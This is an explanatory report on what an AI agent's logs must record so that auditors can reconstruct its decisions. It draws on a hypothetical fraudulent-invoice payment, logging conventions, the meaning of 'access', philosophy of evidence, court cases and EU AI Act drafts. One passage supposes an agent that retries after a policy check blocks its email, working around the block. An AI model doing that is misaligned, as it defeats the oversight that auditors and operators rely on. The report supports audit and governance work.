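# What an AI agent's decision-time records must contain to be auditable

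## What is a decision-time record, and what is it for?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools as well as produce text. The tools may search a company's files, send an email or move money. The software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, executes the tool calls the model requests, and usually writes the log.

A decision-time record is what the system stores about one decision when making it. An account written afterwards differs because its author already knows how the decision turned out. The model retains nothing from a call after it ends, so anyone who later judges the action depends on what the harness stored and any traces the action left in other systems.

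In a hypothetical case, an accounts agent paid an invoice of 48,200 euros to a supplier's newly changed bank account at 10:02 on 14 March. The agent could search 40,000 documents. Its query returned 20 results, and the harness passed the top 5 to the model. A memo warning that the account change was fraudulent ranked 11th, so it was not among them.

### One turn of the loop

The payment takes six steps.

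1. An employee or a scheduled job gives the agent an instruction: settle this invoice. The harness adds standing instructions that the firm wrote in advance and a list of the tools the model may call.
2. The agent sends a query to an index of the 40,000 documents. The search engine scores the documents against the query and returns the best 20.
3. The harness assembles the context, which is the exact text and other input that it will send to the model in this one call. Models accept a limited amount of input and providers charge by length, so harnesses trim. This one keeps five documents and drops fifteen. Others also shorten documents, or replace the older part of a conversation with a summary.
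4. The harness sends the context to the model. The model returns either text or a structured request to call a tool, here a request to pay 48,200 euros to the new account.
5. The harness checks the request against whatever rules the firm has configured and executes it.
6. The bank's system returns a confirmation. The harness appends it to the conversation, and the next turn begins from there.

The case is awkward to examine because no component malfunctioned. The search engine ranked the documents, the harness kept to its limit of five, and the model acted on documents that contained no warning.

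### What ordinary logs capture

Software teams logged their systems long before agents existed, mostly to find faults and watch costs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes formats that many logging tools share, and it has extended them to agents. Their basic unit is the span, a timed log entry for one operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* mention completing a financial transaction as something an agent might do for its user.

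OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a model call, a retrieval and a tool execution. Some fields are required or recommended, while others are opt-in, so a logging tool omits them until the operator turns them on.

| Operation | Required or recommended fields | Opt-in fields |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Operation name; provider and data source, where applicable | Query text; identifiers and relevance scores of the documents |
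| Model call | Model name, settings such as temperature, token counts, reason the output ended | Standing instructions, messages sent, reply, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool name, call identifier | Arguments, result |

With the opt-in fields off, the log for 14 March would show that the agent queried a document source, called a named model with a certain number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and ran a payment tool. It would not include the sum, the account number, the five documents, or any sign of the memo.

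The project chose this default for practical reasons. Instructions and messages are often long and sensitive, storing them costs money, and privacy rules may restrict their storage. A firm may also want to give some staff access to operational data and others access to user data. These reasons apply equally to audit records.

An operator who switches everything on gets far more, including the messages in the order the harness sent them, but gaps remain. Under OpenTelemetry, each retrieved document should have at least an identifier and a score, so the log could list the memo in 11th place without its text. If somebody later edited or deleted the memo, the identifier would lead to the wrong text or to none. Logging tools may also let users truncate the messages. A reader would have to compare the retrieval entry with the model-call entry to infer that the harness cut the 20 documents to 5.

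OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* are still in development and have moved to their own repository. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, likewise describes content capture under the current version as opt-in.

Practice varies widely around this baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines traces as complete execution records, yet its sample code for a model call logs the model's name and the number of tokens in the messages. Commercial platforms such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Datadog capture model inputs and outputs, according to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Developers can add other fields, but each team does it in its own way, which the paper compares to typing customer addresses into a notes field instead of separate columns for street and city. Firms can therefore already store the context, but whether a particular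 firm has done so often depends on settings its engineers chose for debugging.

### Auditing, auditability and accountability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing, auditability and accountability. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that process to work. Accountability is the goal, the state in which an auditor can determine whether the system complied and who answers for a violation. In the invoice case, the firm could hire excellent auditors in April and still be unable to reconstruct what the agent did if the log for 14 March lacks the account number.

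Their example is an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The auditor wants to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Suppose the log shows the query and the email but omits that a policy check blocked a first version, that the agent retried with different content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those entries, the auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent worked around a block.

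A log can also list every action and still be useless. Nian and colleagues describe a database call logged without its query or the data it returned. They model a step as a type, an input, an output, a time and circumstances, such as who called whom and whether anyone had approved. For the payment, the input is the sum and the account number, and the output is the bank's confirmation. An entry that reads "payment tool called, 10:02" records only the type and the time.

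When a record lacks a needed field, the correct verdict may be "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". Suppose the firm requires a person to approve any payment to a changed account. If the record's schema (the list of its required fields and their types) has no field for approvals, and no other record supplies one, logging more of the other events will not settle whether anyone approved this payment. Reporting a violation would be wrong, because a missing approval record does not show that nobody approved the payment.

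*Auditable Agents* is a position paper. Its supporting evidence comes from tools its authors built, and they acknowledge that they have not fully audited a deployed system. The definitions don't depend on that evidence, but the paper doesn't prove that the scheme works in practice.

### Completeness, integrity and fidelity

A record can fail in three separate ways, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

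A record is complete when it contains everything the stated standard requires. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's log carries valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The signatures can't show which happened because they authenticate only the entries that somebody submitted. The gateway's log is an independent record, meaning one written by a party or component that the agent and its harness don't control. For the invoice, the bank's statement would be an independent record of the payment but not of the search.

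Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since the harness wrote it. After the loss comes to light, an administrator might edit the stored account number so that the payment appears to have gone to the supplier's old account. A hash chain can expose this edit because each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, and the changed entry would no longer match the fingerprint in the next one. An outside party must hold a copy of a later fingerprint, or the administrator could hide the edit by recomputing the rest of the chain.

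Fidelity means that the record matches what happened. Suppose the harness logs the five documents it selected, then cuts the last two pages from one of them to fit the model's input limit. The entry lists five whole documents, but the model received less. The entry would still pass the usual checks on a signed log, because every required field has a value and nobody has tampered with anything.

Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. Zhao borrows it from ISA 315, an international auditing standard that distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). Terms are less settled in the agent literature. Nian and colleagues use "record fidelity" for the share of required fields that survive for each recorded action, which this report treats as part of completeness.

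### Who reads the records

The operator, here the firm that runs the accounts agent, reads the agent's logs more often than anyone else, mostly to fix problems. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, lists debugging, compliance auditing and post-incident analysis as the external uses of such logs. The harness can also use them, for instance to keep the details of a failed tool call for later attempts. After the loss, the firm's engineers would want the query, the ranked list and the cut-off of five, because together these explain how the warning was left out of the agent's context, and because the engineers can change all three.

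A firm that bought its agent from a vendor also wants to know whether the vendor's claims are true. Zhao advises buyers to ask, before signing, who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. By default the agent's side writes the log, so after a loss, the party holding the evidence may also be one that the evidence could harm.

Regulators will usually want to know whether a whole class of decisions followed a rule, across firms and over months, rather than whether one invoice did, so they need the same fields in the same form each time. Laws have begun to require logs, but, as Zhao points out, Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

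A court may have to decide who bears the loss of 48,200 euros, and the argument is likely to depend on what the firm knew, or should have known, at 10:02. Records support only part of such a finding. In Zhao's case, a chat interface logged a confirmation under an employee's account, which is evidence of an event in the interface but does not establish what the employee understood or intended. A finding that the payment broke company policy would also not settle liability by itself.

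The incident investigator looks for the cause and probably needs the most from the record. A natural method is replay, which means running the recorded decision again, perhaps with the memo added to the documents to see whether the model would have held the payment back. The investigator can do this only if the record includes the whole context, the model version and the settings.

Several designers have started from questions like these and designed records to answer them. *Brain API* (2026) compares two kinds of record on six questions that an auditor might ask, with no access to the system or its policies. One is the log of an admission controller, which receives a single proposed action and accepts or rejects it. The other is a decision record from the paper's own system, which also keeps the alternatives and their ranking. The log held enough information to answer 2 of the 6 questions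 on average, and the decision record held enough to answer all 6. The paper supplies both the system and the questions, so that score is unsurprising. The log's failures are more informative. It could not show what the alternatives were, which capability the system chose from among several, or whether the choice followed from the ranking. But checking the choice against the ranking confirms only that the system took the top-ranked option that policy allowed, so a payment chosen in ignorance of the memo could pass.

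*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record from which an auditor can learn what the system decided and why, including when the system altered a request or referred it to a person. The "why" in this record is a list of the policy clauses that produced the decision. That list would satisfy a compliance officer, but an investigator asking why the model accepted a new account number at face value would learn little from it.

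Other schemas include the information behind the decision. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for clinical systems, lists a timestamp, pointers into the patient's record and a hash of the context among the fields meant to reconstruct the system's input. An auditor can use the hash to check whether a surviving copy of the context is genuine, but not to recover a lost one. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), compliance logs typically record that a decision took place and which system made it, while a fuller record also covers the model version, the thresholds applied and the data available.

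It is hard to decide what information was "available" at 10:02 and how much of it the firm should have stored. The model had five documents in its context, the harness had received twenty, and the agent could have searched for any of 40,000. The memo ranked 11th, so it reached the harness but not the model. If the firm kept only the five documents, its record would match exactly what the model saw, but a reader would find no trace of the warning. If it kept the list of twenty, a reader would find the memo and might conclude that the firm had the warning and paid anyway. Preserving the state of all 40,000 documents for every invoice would cost far more and expose far more information.

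## What counts as information the agent had access to?

The firm's lawyer could argue that the agent never had access to the memo's warning, and the supplier's lawyer could argue that it did. They would be using different senses of "access", which has at least four.

| Sense | Meaning | The memo at 10:02 | What an auditor needs to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | The agent could have fetched it with its tools and permissions | Yes | The state of the index and the permissions at 10:02 |
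| Returned | A search or tool handed it to the harness | Yes, in 11th place | The full list of results |
| Shown | It was in the context | No | A copy of the context |
| Used | It affected the output | No | Usually an experiment, such as a replay without the item |

The senses mostly nest, because a search returns only what the agent can reach, and the harness shows the model only some of what comes back. An employee's instruction is an exception because it enters the context without a search. "Used" is much harder to establish than the others and requires its own methods of measurement. The memo is an easy case because it was outside the context, so it couldn't have affected that call.

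### From the store to the context

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, give a notation that separates a whole memory store from the part in play at one step. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, here the invoice, and a retrieval function picks material from the store $M$:

$$m_t = \text{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

The model then draws an action $a_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the standing instructions $I$, the observation and the retrieved material:

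$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set in training. If $M$ is the index of 40,000 documents, then $m_t$ is the five that the model received, since only those could influence the payment. The notation has one step from store to context, but the accounts agent first searched the index and then cut the results to five. A schema modelled on these formulas, with one field for the store and one for the retrieved material, would have no field for a memo that ranked 11th in the search and was cut.

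Permissions, search ranking and trimming each change what ends up in $m_t$, and different people in the firm usually control them.

An agent can reach only what its permissions allow. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) distinguishes everything in the accepted version of a store from the smaller set that a given requester may use for a given purpose and within a given scope. The paper calls the larger set "reachable", but here the word refers only to the smaller one. For example, the firm might let the same agent open the fraud team's folder when it screens suppliers but not when it pays invoices. If the memo was in that folder, the firm had the warning but the agent could not have fetched it. An auditor who arrives in April also needs the permissions as they stood on 14 March, because an administrator may have changed them after the loss.

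The memo's rank in the search results, and so whether the search returned it, depended on the wording of the query and on the other documents in the index. A query about changed bank details might have put it first, while ten more routine emails from the supplier could have pushed it out of the top 20. In a large store, "reachable" is therefore a weak claim, because it means only that some query would have found the item, not that the agent had any reason to run that query.

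Trimming the context leaves the model with only part of the agent's history. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a context manager, a program that rebuilds the context at every step. It keeps the full interaction history in an archive and gives the model the task, a short progress note, the latest steps, and any older fragments that a trained selector scores as relevant. In the paper's example, the agent looks up some coworkers' records at step 9 and needs them again at step 33 to send payments, and the selector brings them back. An item can therefore enter the context, drop out and return without ever leaving the archive, so a copy of the context at one step does not show what the model received at the next.

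The CarryOn experiments also show how much the selection matters. On AppWorld, a benchmark of 168 tasks across everyday apps, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 43.5% of the tasks with the full history in its context, 11.9% when a simple retrieval method chose from the history, and 79.8% with CarryOn. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, CarryOn beat the full history by 13.3 percentage points. Firms therefore have good reasons to trim the history, and showing the model everything would be a poor remedy for the missed memo. But an auditor who had only the archive would not know which information the model was given, and the scores depended on that selection.

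### Cases where the senses blur

**Knowledge in the weights.** A model may have learned facts about the supplier, or about invoice fraud in general, during training. Luo and colleagues treat this knowledge as fixed content of $\theta$, separate from $M$. It can affect every output, but no search returns it and no log entry records its arrival. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) tests models on invented restaurants, districts and electrical substations because models can answer questions about real ones from memory. None of the four senses fits this kind of knowledge well. If a record names the exact model version and the provider still offers it, someone can question the same model later. That could show that the model can produce the fact when asked, but not that the fact played any part on 14 March.

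**Additions by the model provider.** A company that hosts a model can place its own instructions ahead of the operator's, or run a web search on its own servers and feed the results straight to the model. The model then receives more text than the harness sent and logged. The model is shown this extra text in the full sense, but the operator can't record it with any logging option. Only the provider's log could supply it. Without that log, the operator's record of the context is incomplete, and the operator can't determine whether the additions mattered.

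When a harness summarises earlier conversation, an auditor needs both the summary, because the model received it, and the text it replaced, to see what was lost. For example, an employee might write early in a long conversation that a supplier's bank change is "with security for checking", and the harness might later condense the exchange to "supplier has new bank details". The call that led to the payment would then lack the caution, though the model had received it in an earlier call. Li and colleagues give this loss of exact detail as a reason to select original fragments instead of summarising. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, found log entries that at least show where the software had summarised the context.

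**Live web pages.** The content at a web address can change within seconds, and *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that it can change even while the model is deciding what to do with the page. If the log records only the address, an auditor also needs a copy of the page as the harness captured it to know what the model was shown.

**Other agents.** The firm might also run a second agent to screen supplier emails. That agent could flag the bank change as suspicious, yet send the accounts agent a handover note that reads "supplier details updated, three messages processed". Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) warn in *Before Agents Decide*, a position paper without experiments, that a handoff can leave out where information came from, hide a disagreement, or drop details the receiver needs, and that the receiver can't recover the missing information by reasoning further. In this example,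 the flag was shown to the screening agent but was at best reachable for the accounts agent, if it had some way to ask. A claim about access therefore has to name the agent. In a firm with many agents, the total information shown to all of them will be far more than any one of them had when it acted.

### When does the decision happen?

In the original case, the model call and the payment both happened at 10:02. Many firms would have a person approve the payment in between. Suppose the model requests the payment at 10:02, a manager approves it at 11:30, and the bank executes it at 16:00. Suppose also that the memo did not exist at 10:02 and its author filed it at 10:40. The memo was then unavailable at the model call, available at the approval, and had been on file for more than five hours when the bank sent the money.

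Merimi and colleagues separate six times for this kind of case. Somebody writes the evidence at $t_w$, and somebody or something last verifies it at $t_v$. The model decides at $t_d$. The decision stays open to change until a revision deadline $t_r$, takes effect at $t_a$, and has an observable outcome at $t_e$. The age of the evidence at the moment of action is then the sum of two gaps:

$$t_a - t_v = (t_d - t_v) + (t_a - t_d)$$

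A better search shrinks the gap before the decision but can't touch the gap after it. If a fact has a constant chance per hour $\lambda$ of changing, the probability that it still holds when the action takes effect is at most

$$e^{-\lambda (t_a - t_d)}$$

however fresh the evidence was. The paper calls this the freshness ceiling. With a 1% hourly rate of change and the six hours between request and payment, the ceiling is about 94%. Bank details don't change at a constant rate, and fraudsters choose their moment, so the figure only illustrates how the bound works.

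The tests used fictional decisions with streams of invented news. In one, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 a grid operator announces works at a substation that turns out to supply the restaurant's district. In a set of 75 such decisions, 48 needed to change because of later news. With no news delivered, all three models tested on that set scored 36%, the share of decisions that should have stood, because, by design, a decision that received no news kept its original choice. Across the five models and three test sets, models switched in 91 to 100% of cases once decisive news arrived. They were much less reliable at recognising news that did not matter. Given exactly the related notices, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned every decision where the disruption would end before the planned activity, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept them all.

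Late information can therefore make a decision worse, so an auditor can't assume that a newer document would have led to a better payment. A change in the evidence may also make no difference. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent has found to be validated and ready for promotion. An audit update may raise the snapshot's version number without affecting its eligibility, while a failed validation raises the number and makes promotion unsafe. A check that compares version numbers would stop promotion in both cases, but a check on the facts that govern promotion would stop it only after the failed validation. If someone had corrected the supplier's telephone number at 10:30, a log with only version numbers would show that the supplier's entry changed between request and payment, but not whether the change mattered.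 Security researchers study the same interval because an attacker can exploit it, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it as the separation between reading a state in one step and acting on it in the next.

The right moment to use depends on the purpose, so a record with only one timestamp is not enough. The model's output can be judged only against what the model was shown at $t_d$. The manager made a separate decision at 11:30, and all four senses apply to that decision too. If the approval screen displayed only the supplier's name and the sum, the manager was shown less than the model. The firm could still have stopped the payment at any time up to the revision deadline, so it seems fair to judge the firm by the information that had reached it by then.

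### Rebuilding what was visible

Records kept for daily work rarely show afterwards what information an agent had access to. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, counts 88 works that deal with audit and finds the area sparse and shallow. Unless a system recorded at the time where its information came from, an auditor can inspect only the memory's current contents.

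Part of the remedy is to record both when each fact was true and when the system held it, an idea that *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) borrows from database design. To correct a fact, the system closes the old entry and adds a new one that points back to it, without overwriting anything. If a memo is dated 12 March but was indexed at 10:15 on the 14th, a search by document date would suggest that the agent could have found it at 10:02 that day, but the record of when the system held it would show that it could not. The paper claims that such a history allows an exact reconstruction of what an agent believed when it decided. Strictly, the history shows only what the store held, and the harness may have left some of that out of the agent's context.

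Sahu and Arora (2026), in *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?*, rebuild the view of a particular person at a particular time. Their example is a payments service that breaks down one evening. By 20:55 the engineers have resolved the incident, and its record has ten timeline entries and a root cause. At 19:05 the same record had three entries, the status "acknowledged" and no root cause. A test that marks an agent against the finished record would penalise the correct answer for 19:05. The remedy is a formula for everything that person $P$ could see at time $t$:

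$$\Sigma(t,P) = \{\, a^* \oplus \delta(a,t) : \tau(a) \le t,\ P \in \text{acc}(a) \,\}$$

For each record $a$ that existed by time $t$ and that $P$ may open, the system takes the final version $a^*$ and applies a stored difference $\delta$ to recover the version at $t$. Fixed rules make most of these changes by deleting later comments, blanking out dates after $t$, and removing values that depend on them. A language model handles the rest, such as working out the incident's earlier status or rewording a description that mentions a fix not yet made. At 19:05 the on-call engineer could open the incident and the team's chat, but a product manager who followed events only by email could see nothing of the incident because the first message reached her at 21:00.

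The system was built to test agents, and the evidence for it is thin. Sahu and Arora tried it on synthetic companies and report early use in which one invented episode yielded dozens of test questions and repeated runs gave identical results. They leave open how to check that a rebuilt past is faithful. An auditor would also worry that a real firm has only what it stored, whereas the designers of a synthetic company know everything that happened. Another concern is that the set acc($a$) has no date, so the formula assumes that permissions never change. Finally, a description that a model has reworded to fit 19:05 may be good enough for a test, but it would be risky as evidence because nobody had that text at 19:05.

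The other design works from the context outwards. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, treat memory as a contract about what each decision may see. Their harness never carries the raw conversation forward. For every decision it composes a fresh message from five named layers:

1. fixed instructions;
2. the format and legal actions for the current type of situation;
3. retrieved rules and facts;
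4. summaries of earlier runs;
5. strategy guides that the current situation triggers.

Each layer has a size limit, so the context stays bounded however long the agent runs, and a reader can tell which layer any passage came from. The team tested the design on Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which a run takes a median of 67 calls to the main model, and released 298 completed runs with their prompt records. At the lowest difficulty, the agent won 3 of 10 games without the stored memory layers and 6 of 10 with the strategy guides added. With so few games, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37). The agent won 6 of 10 games both with and without summaries of earlier runs. Nobody tested whether an outsider could answer an auditor's questions from the archive. The team also didn't run a matched comparison with an agent that carries its whole conversation along, so the restriction's effect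 on performance is unknown.

For the invoice, Sahu and Arora's method would show that the agent could have reached the memo, provided the firm had kept dated versions of its documents and permissions. Named layers would show that the memo was not among the five documents that filled the slot for retrieved material. Neither design, as described, keeps the list of 20 results that included the memo. A firm that adopted both would still have to store what each search returned and what the harness then discarded.

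### Evidence and knowledge in people

Philosophers who hold that a belief is justified when it fits a person's evidence have to say which evidence the person has. Richard Feldman's "Having Evidence" (1988) holds that, of everything stored in someone's mind, only what they are currently thinking of counts as available. Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, calls this the narrow view and objects that it would rule out most of what people know. Someone in a dreamless sleep, for example, still knows which country they live in. For an agent, the narrow view corresponds to "shown", and the objection has less force because an auditor asks about one call at 10:02 and doesn't need to say what the model knew between calls.

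On the wide view, all the information stored in a person's mind counts as their evidence, which corresponds to "reachable". Feldman and a later philosopher, Kevin McCain, both reject this view. McCain gives the example of Sara, who has a memory of rain one day when she was three, so deeply buried that only years of therapy could recover it. It seems wrong to call that memory part of her evidence today. A document that an agent could find only with a bizarre query is in much the same position.

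McCain's account lies between the two. A person has an item as evidence on a question if they are aware of it, or are disposed to bring it to mind when they consider that question. The nearest equivalent for an agent is whatever its harness would normally supply for such a query. With a cut-off of five results, that excludes the memo. Perrine objects with the case of a racist researcher whose published studies support a conclusion about child development, but who habitually thinks of his prejudices instead when he considers it. He could summarise the studies if asked, so they surely remain part of his evidence. The same objection applies to the firm, which should not be able to shrink its agent's evidence by lowering a cut-off. Perrine then considers a looser test, which requires only that the person be able to bring the item to mind. This test would count the memo, since a longer list would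 have included it, and it supports counting what was "returned" together with whatever a sensible second query would have found. Perrine rejects this test too, because some people clearly know things but can't reflect at will.

Another group of philosophers asks about evidence that a person lacks but should have had. Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, argues that someone should have known a fact when they don't know it and others legitimately expect something of them that they can do only if they know it. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* recounts one of his cases, in which a doctor still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers because she has not kept up with the research on bacteria. The expectation comes from her role. People have similar expectations of whoever pays a firm's invoices, probably including that they check for fraud warnings before paying a new account.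 This supports counting "reachable" information as information the agent had access to, but only when the agent's role demands that it have that information.

Goldberg concludes that a belief can be no more justified than it would have been if the person had acquired the missing evidence. Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, finds this odd, because the missing evidence would lower the person's justification before they came across it. He also argues that expectations are an unreliable guide. A referee who always reports within a week creates an expectation but no duty. And someone who asserts a falsehood should have known better, even if there was no evidence to find. *Against normative defeat* (2021) opposes the idea that evidence a person doesn't possess can weaken their standing.

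Two of the objections in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* also apply to agents. If social expectations set the standard, a community with bad habits gets a bad standard, and an industry in which nobody searched for fraud warnings could not be faulted for missing them. The chapter also separates responding well to the evidence at hand from conducting an inquiry responsibly over time. Requesting the payment may have been a reasonable response to five documents that contained no warning, but a search that gave the agent only five results before a payment of 48,200 euros was a poor inquiry. An auditor can judge the response from the context, but also needs the query, the list of results and the cut-off to judge the inquiry.

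Courts similarly distinguish actual knowledge, which a person has if they were in fact aware of something, from constructive knowledge, which they have if a reasonable person in their position would have been aware of it. The United States Supreme Court considered actual knowledge in *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). A member of a retirement plan had three years to sue from the date he had "actual knowledge" of an alleged breach, and Intel had sent him the relevant disclosures. According to SCOTUSblog, Intel argued that receiving such a document was enough to know what it said, but all nine justices held that a person does not necessarily have actual knowledge of the contents of disclosures he received but did not read, or can't recall reading. By that reasoning, an agent does not have actual knowledge of a memo that reached only the harness, so a record that the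 memo was "returned" is not enough to show that the agent knew what it said.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts made by software. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange triggered forced purchases, and B2C2's trading program sold ether to the exchange's customers at about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price. Quoine argued that the contracts could not stand because B2C2 had known, or should have known, that the buyers were mistaken. A program cannot have knowledge in the legal sense, so the court looked at the programmer. The majority asked whether he had written the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not. One judge dissented and would have let the court set a contract aside if the mistake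 would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

The court also considered only what the programmer knew from the writing of the program up to the formation of the contract. *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (Clifford Chance, 2020) explains that an email he sent the next morning about a "major" database breakdown fell outside this period, since it showed only what he thought after learning of the trades. The judges refused to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal and considering everything then known. For agent records, this favours storing information with a timestamp as it arrives over any later account of what everyone would have thought.

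Constructive knowledge corresponds to "reachable" information, but only what a reasonable person would have looked for. The court also treated wilful blindness, shutting one's eyes to the obvious, as actual knowledge. An operator who set a low cut-off to keep warnings away from the model might fall under that rule, and a log of configuration changes would be important evidence.

The comparison between agents and people fails in several places. Courts infer a person's awareness from the circumstances because nobody can copy the contents of a mind at a given moment. A harness can copy an agent's context exactly, which makes "shown" far easier to prove for an agent than for a plan member with unopened mail. But the copy doesn't prove that the agent was aware of everything in it. A model can receive a warning on page 40 and produce the same output it would have produced without it, and there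 is no agreed answer on whether that is more like reading and forgetting or never reading at all. The closest match to actual knowledge in an agent is an item both shown and used.

A person's memory and judgment also belong to one person, but in the invoice case an employee wrote the memo, engineers chose the cut-off, a vendor may have supplied the search engine, and a model requested the payment. The firm might have known of the fraud through the employee even if its agent had no access to the memo in any sense. Legal doctrine on programs gives limited help here. The Singapore court could look to what the programmer knew because both trading programs were deterministic and had done exactly what they were written to do. In the invoice case, the engineer who set the limit of five made no decision about this supplier and could not have predicted from the code what the model would do with the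 five documents it received.

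## What do laws and draft standards require agents to record?

The invoice dispute would be easier to settle if a rule had specified what the firm's log must contain. The EU AI Act comes closest, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems, and an agent that pays suppliers is probably not one. The high-risk category covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products already under EU safety law (Annex I), such as lifts and medical devices. If the firm also had the agent sift job applications, the logging duties would apply to that use. The documents that describe agent records in more detail are all drafts or voluntary guidance.

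### The EU AI Act

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically over its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may come to present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
2. monitoring after the sale by the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market;
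3. monitoring in daily use by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

For most systems, the article lists no fields to record, and the Act doesn't define an event. If the Act covered the accounts agent, a log with the time, sum and account number of each payment, but nothing about the search, could arguably serve all three purposes, because it would let the firm and its vendor notice unusual payments. The article doesn't clearly require a record of what the agent could reach, what a search returned, what the harness showed the model or what the model used.

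The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, lists the minimum records: the start and end of each session, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If a wanted person walked past the camera and the system found no match, Article 12 would not require anyone to keep the image. A similar rule for the invoice would preserve the name of the index, the query and the name of the approving manager, but not the list of 20 results.

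Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

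For a payment on 14 March, the six months would end in mid-September. The log would still have to exist if the firm uncovered the fraud in April, but the firm might have lawfully deleted it by the time a supplier sued in October. The duty also wouldn't cover any instructions or search results added by a separate company that hosted the model, because the firm doesn't control that company's logs and the company isn't the provider of the accounts agent.

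None of these logging duties applies yet. Under the amended timetable in Zhao, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

### The two logging standards

Standards bodies are writing some of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has a draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1). Anyone who claims to follow it must also follow parts of an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division as deliberate, with the international standard providing the technical specification and the European standard linking it to the Act.

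Neither text is currently binding. Smith reported in June 2026 that 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that 18229-1 had gone out for comment. Standards catalogues still list both as unpublished, with planned European publication dates of 14 June 2027 for 24970 and 30 May 2027 for 18229-1. Even after publication, compliance with 18229-1 would be voluntary. But if the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

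The European draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't occur. A missing approval before a payment to a new account is an event under that definition, and a provider could choose to log it. The log would then show that no approval was given, which most agent logs leave unclear.

Its definition of traceability is less helpful. For the purposes of Article 12, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The accounts agent would probably pass, because it was running the version the vendor sold and paying invoices is its purpose. Its record could meet this definition without containing any trace of the memo.

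CEN has the provider decide how much traceability a system needs, based on the hazardous situations the provider has identified. If one of those situations could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed, which could take far longer than six months. But "harm" means injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those, so a firm's loss of 48,200 euros would not qualify by itself.

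The draft also defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness. An auditor who reads that a log meets an integrity requirement should therefore check whether the writer meant this definition or only that nobody has altered the log.

The version of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that national bodies voted on last winter is organised around triggers, the events that should cause a system to write an entry. Some triggers occur during operation, such as software errors, outlier inputs, and user requests and their outcomes. Others come from automated monitoring, such as detected attacks or a model drifting from its earlier behaviour, and a third group comes from human oversight.

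In the invoice case, the instruction to settle the invoice and the completed payment would each trigger an entry. No listed trigger covers a search returning results or a harness cutting them from 20 to 5. The new account number might trigger an entry as an outlier, but only if the system classified it as unusual.

The fields are also weighted towards malfunctions. VDE summarises the information to log as error codes and messages, the severity and context of each error, the steps taken to recover from it, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The error fields would be empty for 14 March because no component malfunctioned. VDE also notes that the standard imposes no fixed schema, and the sample data structure in its annex is optional. Two firms could therefore both comply while keeping records that an auditor couldn't compare.

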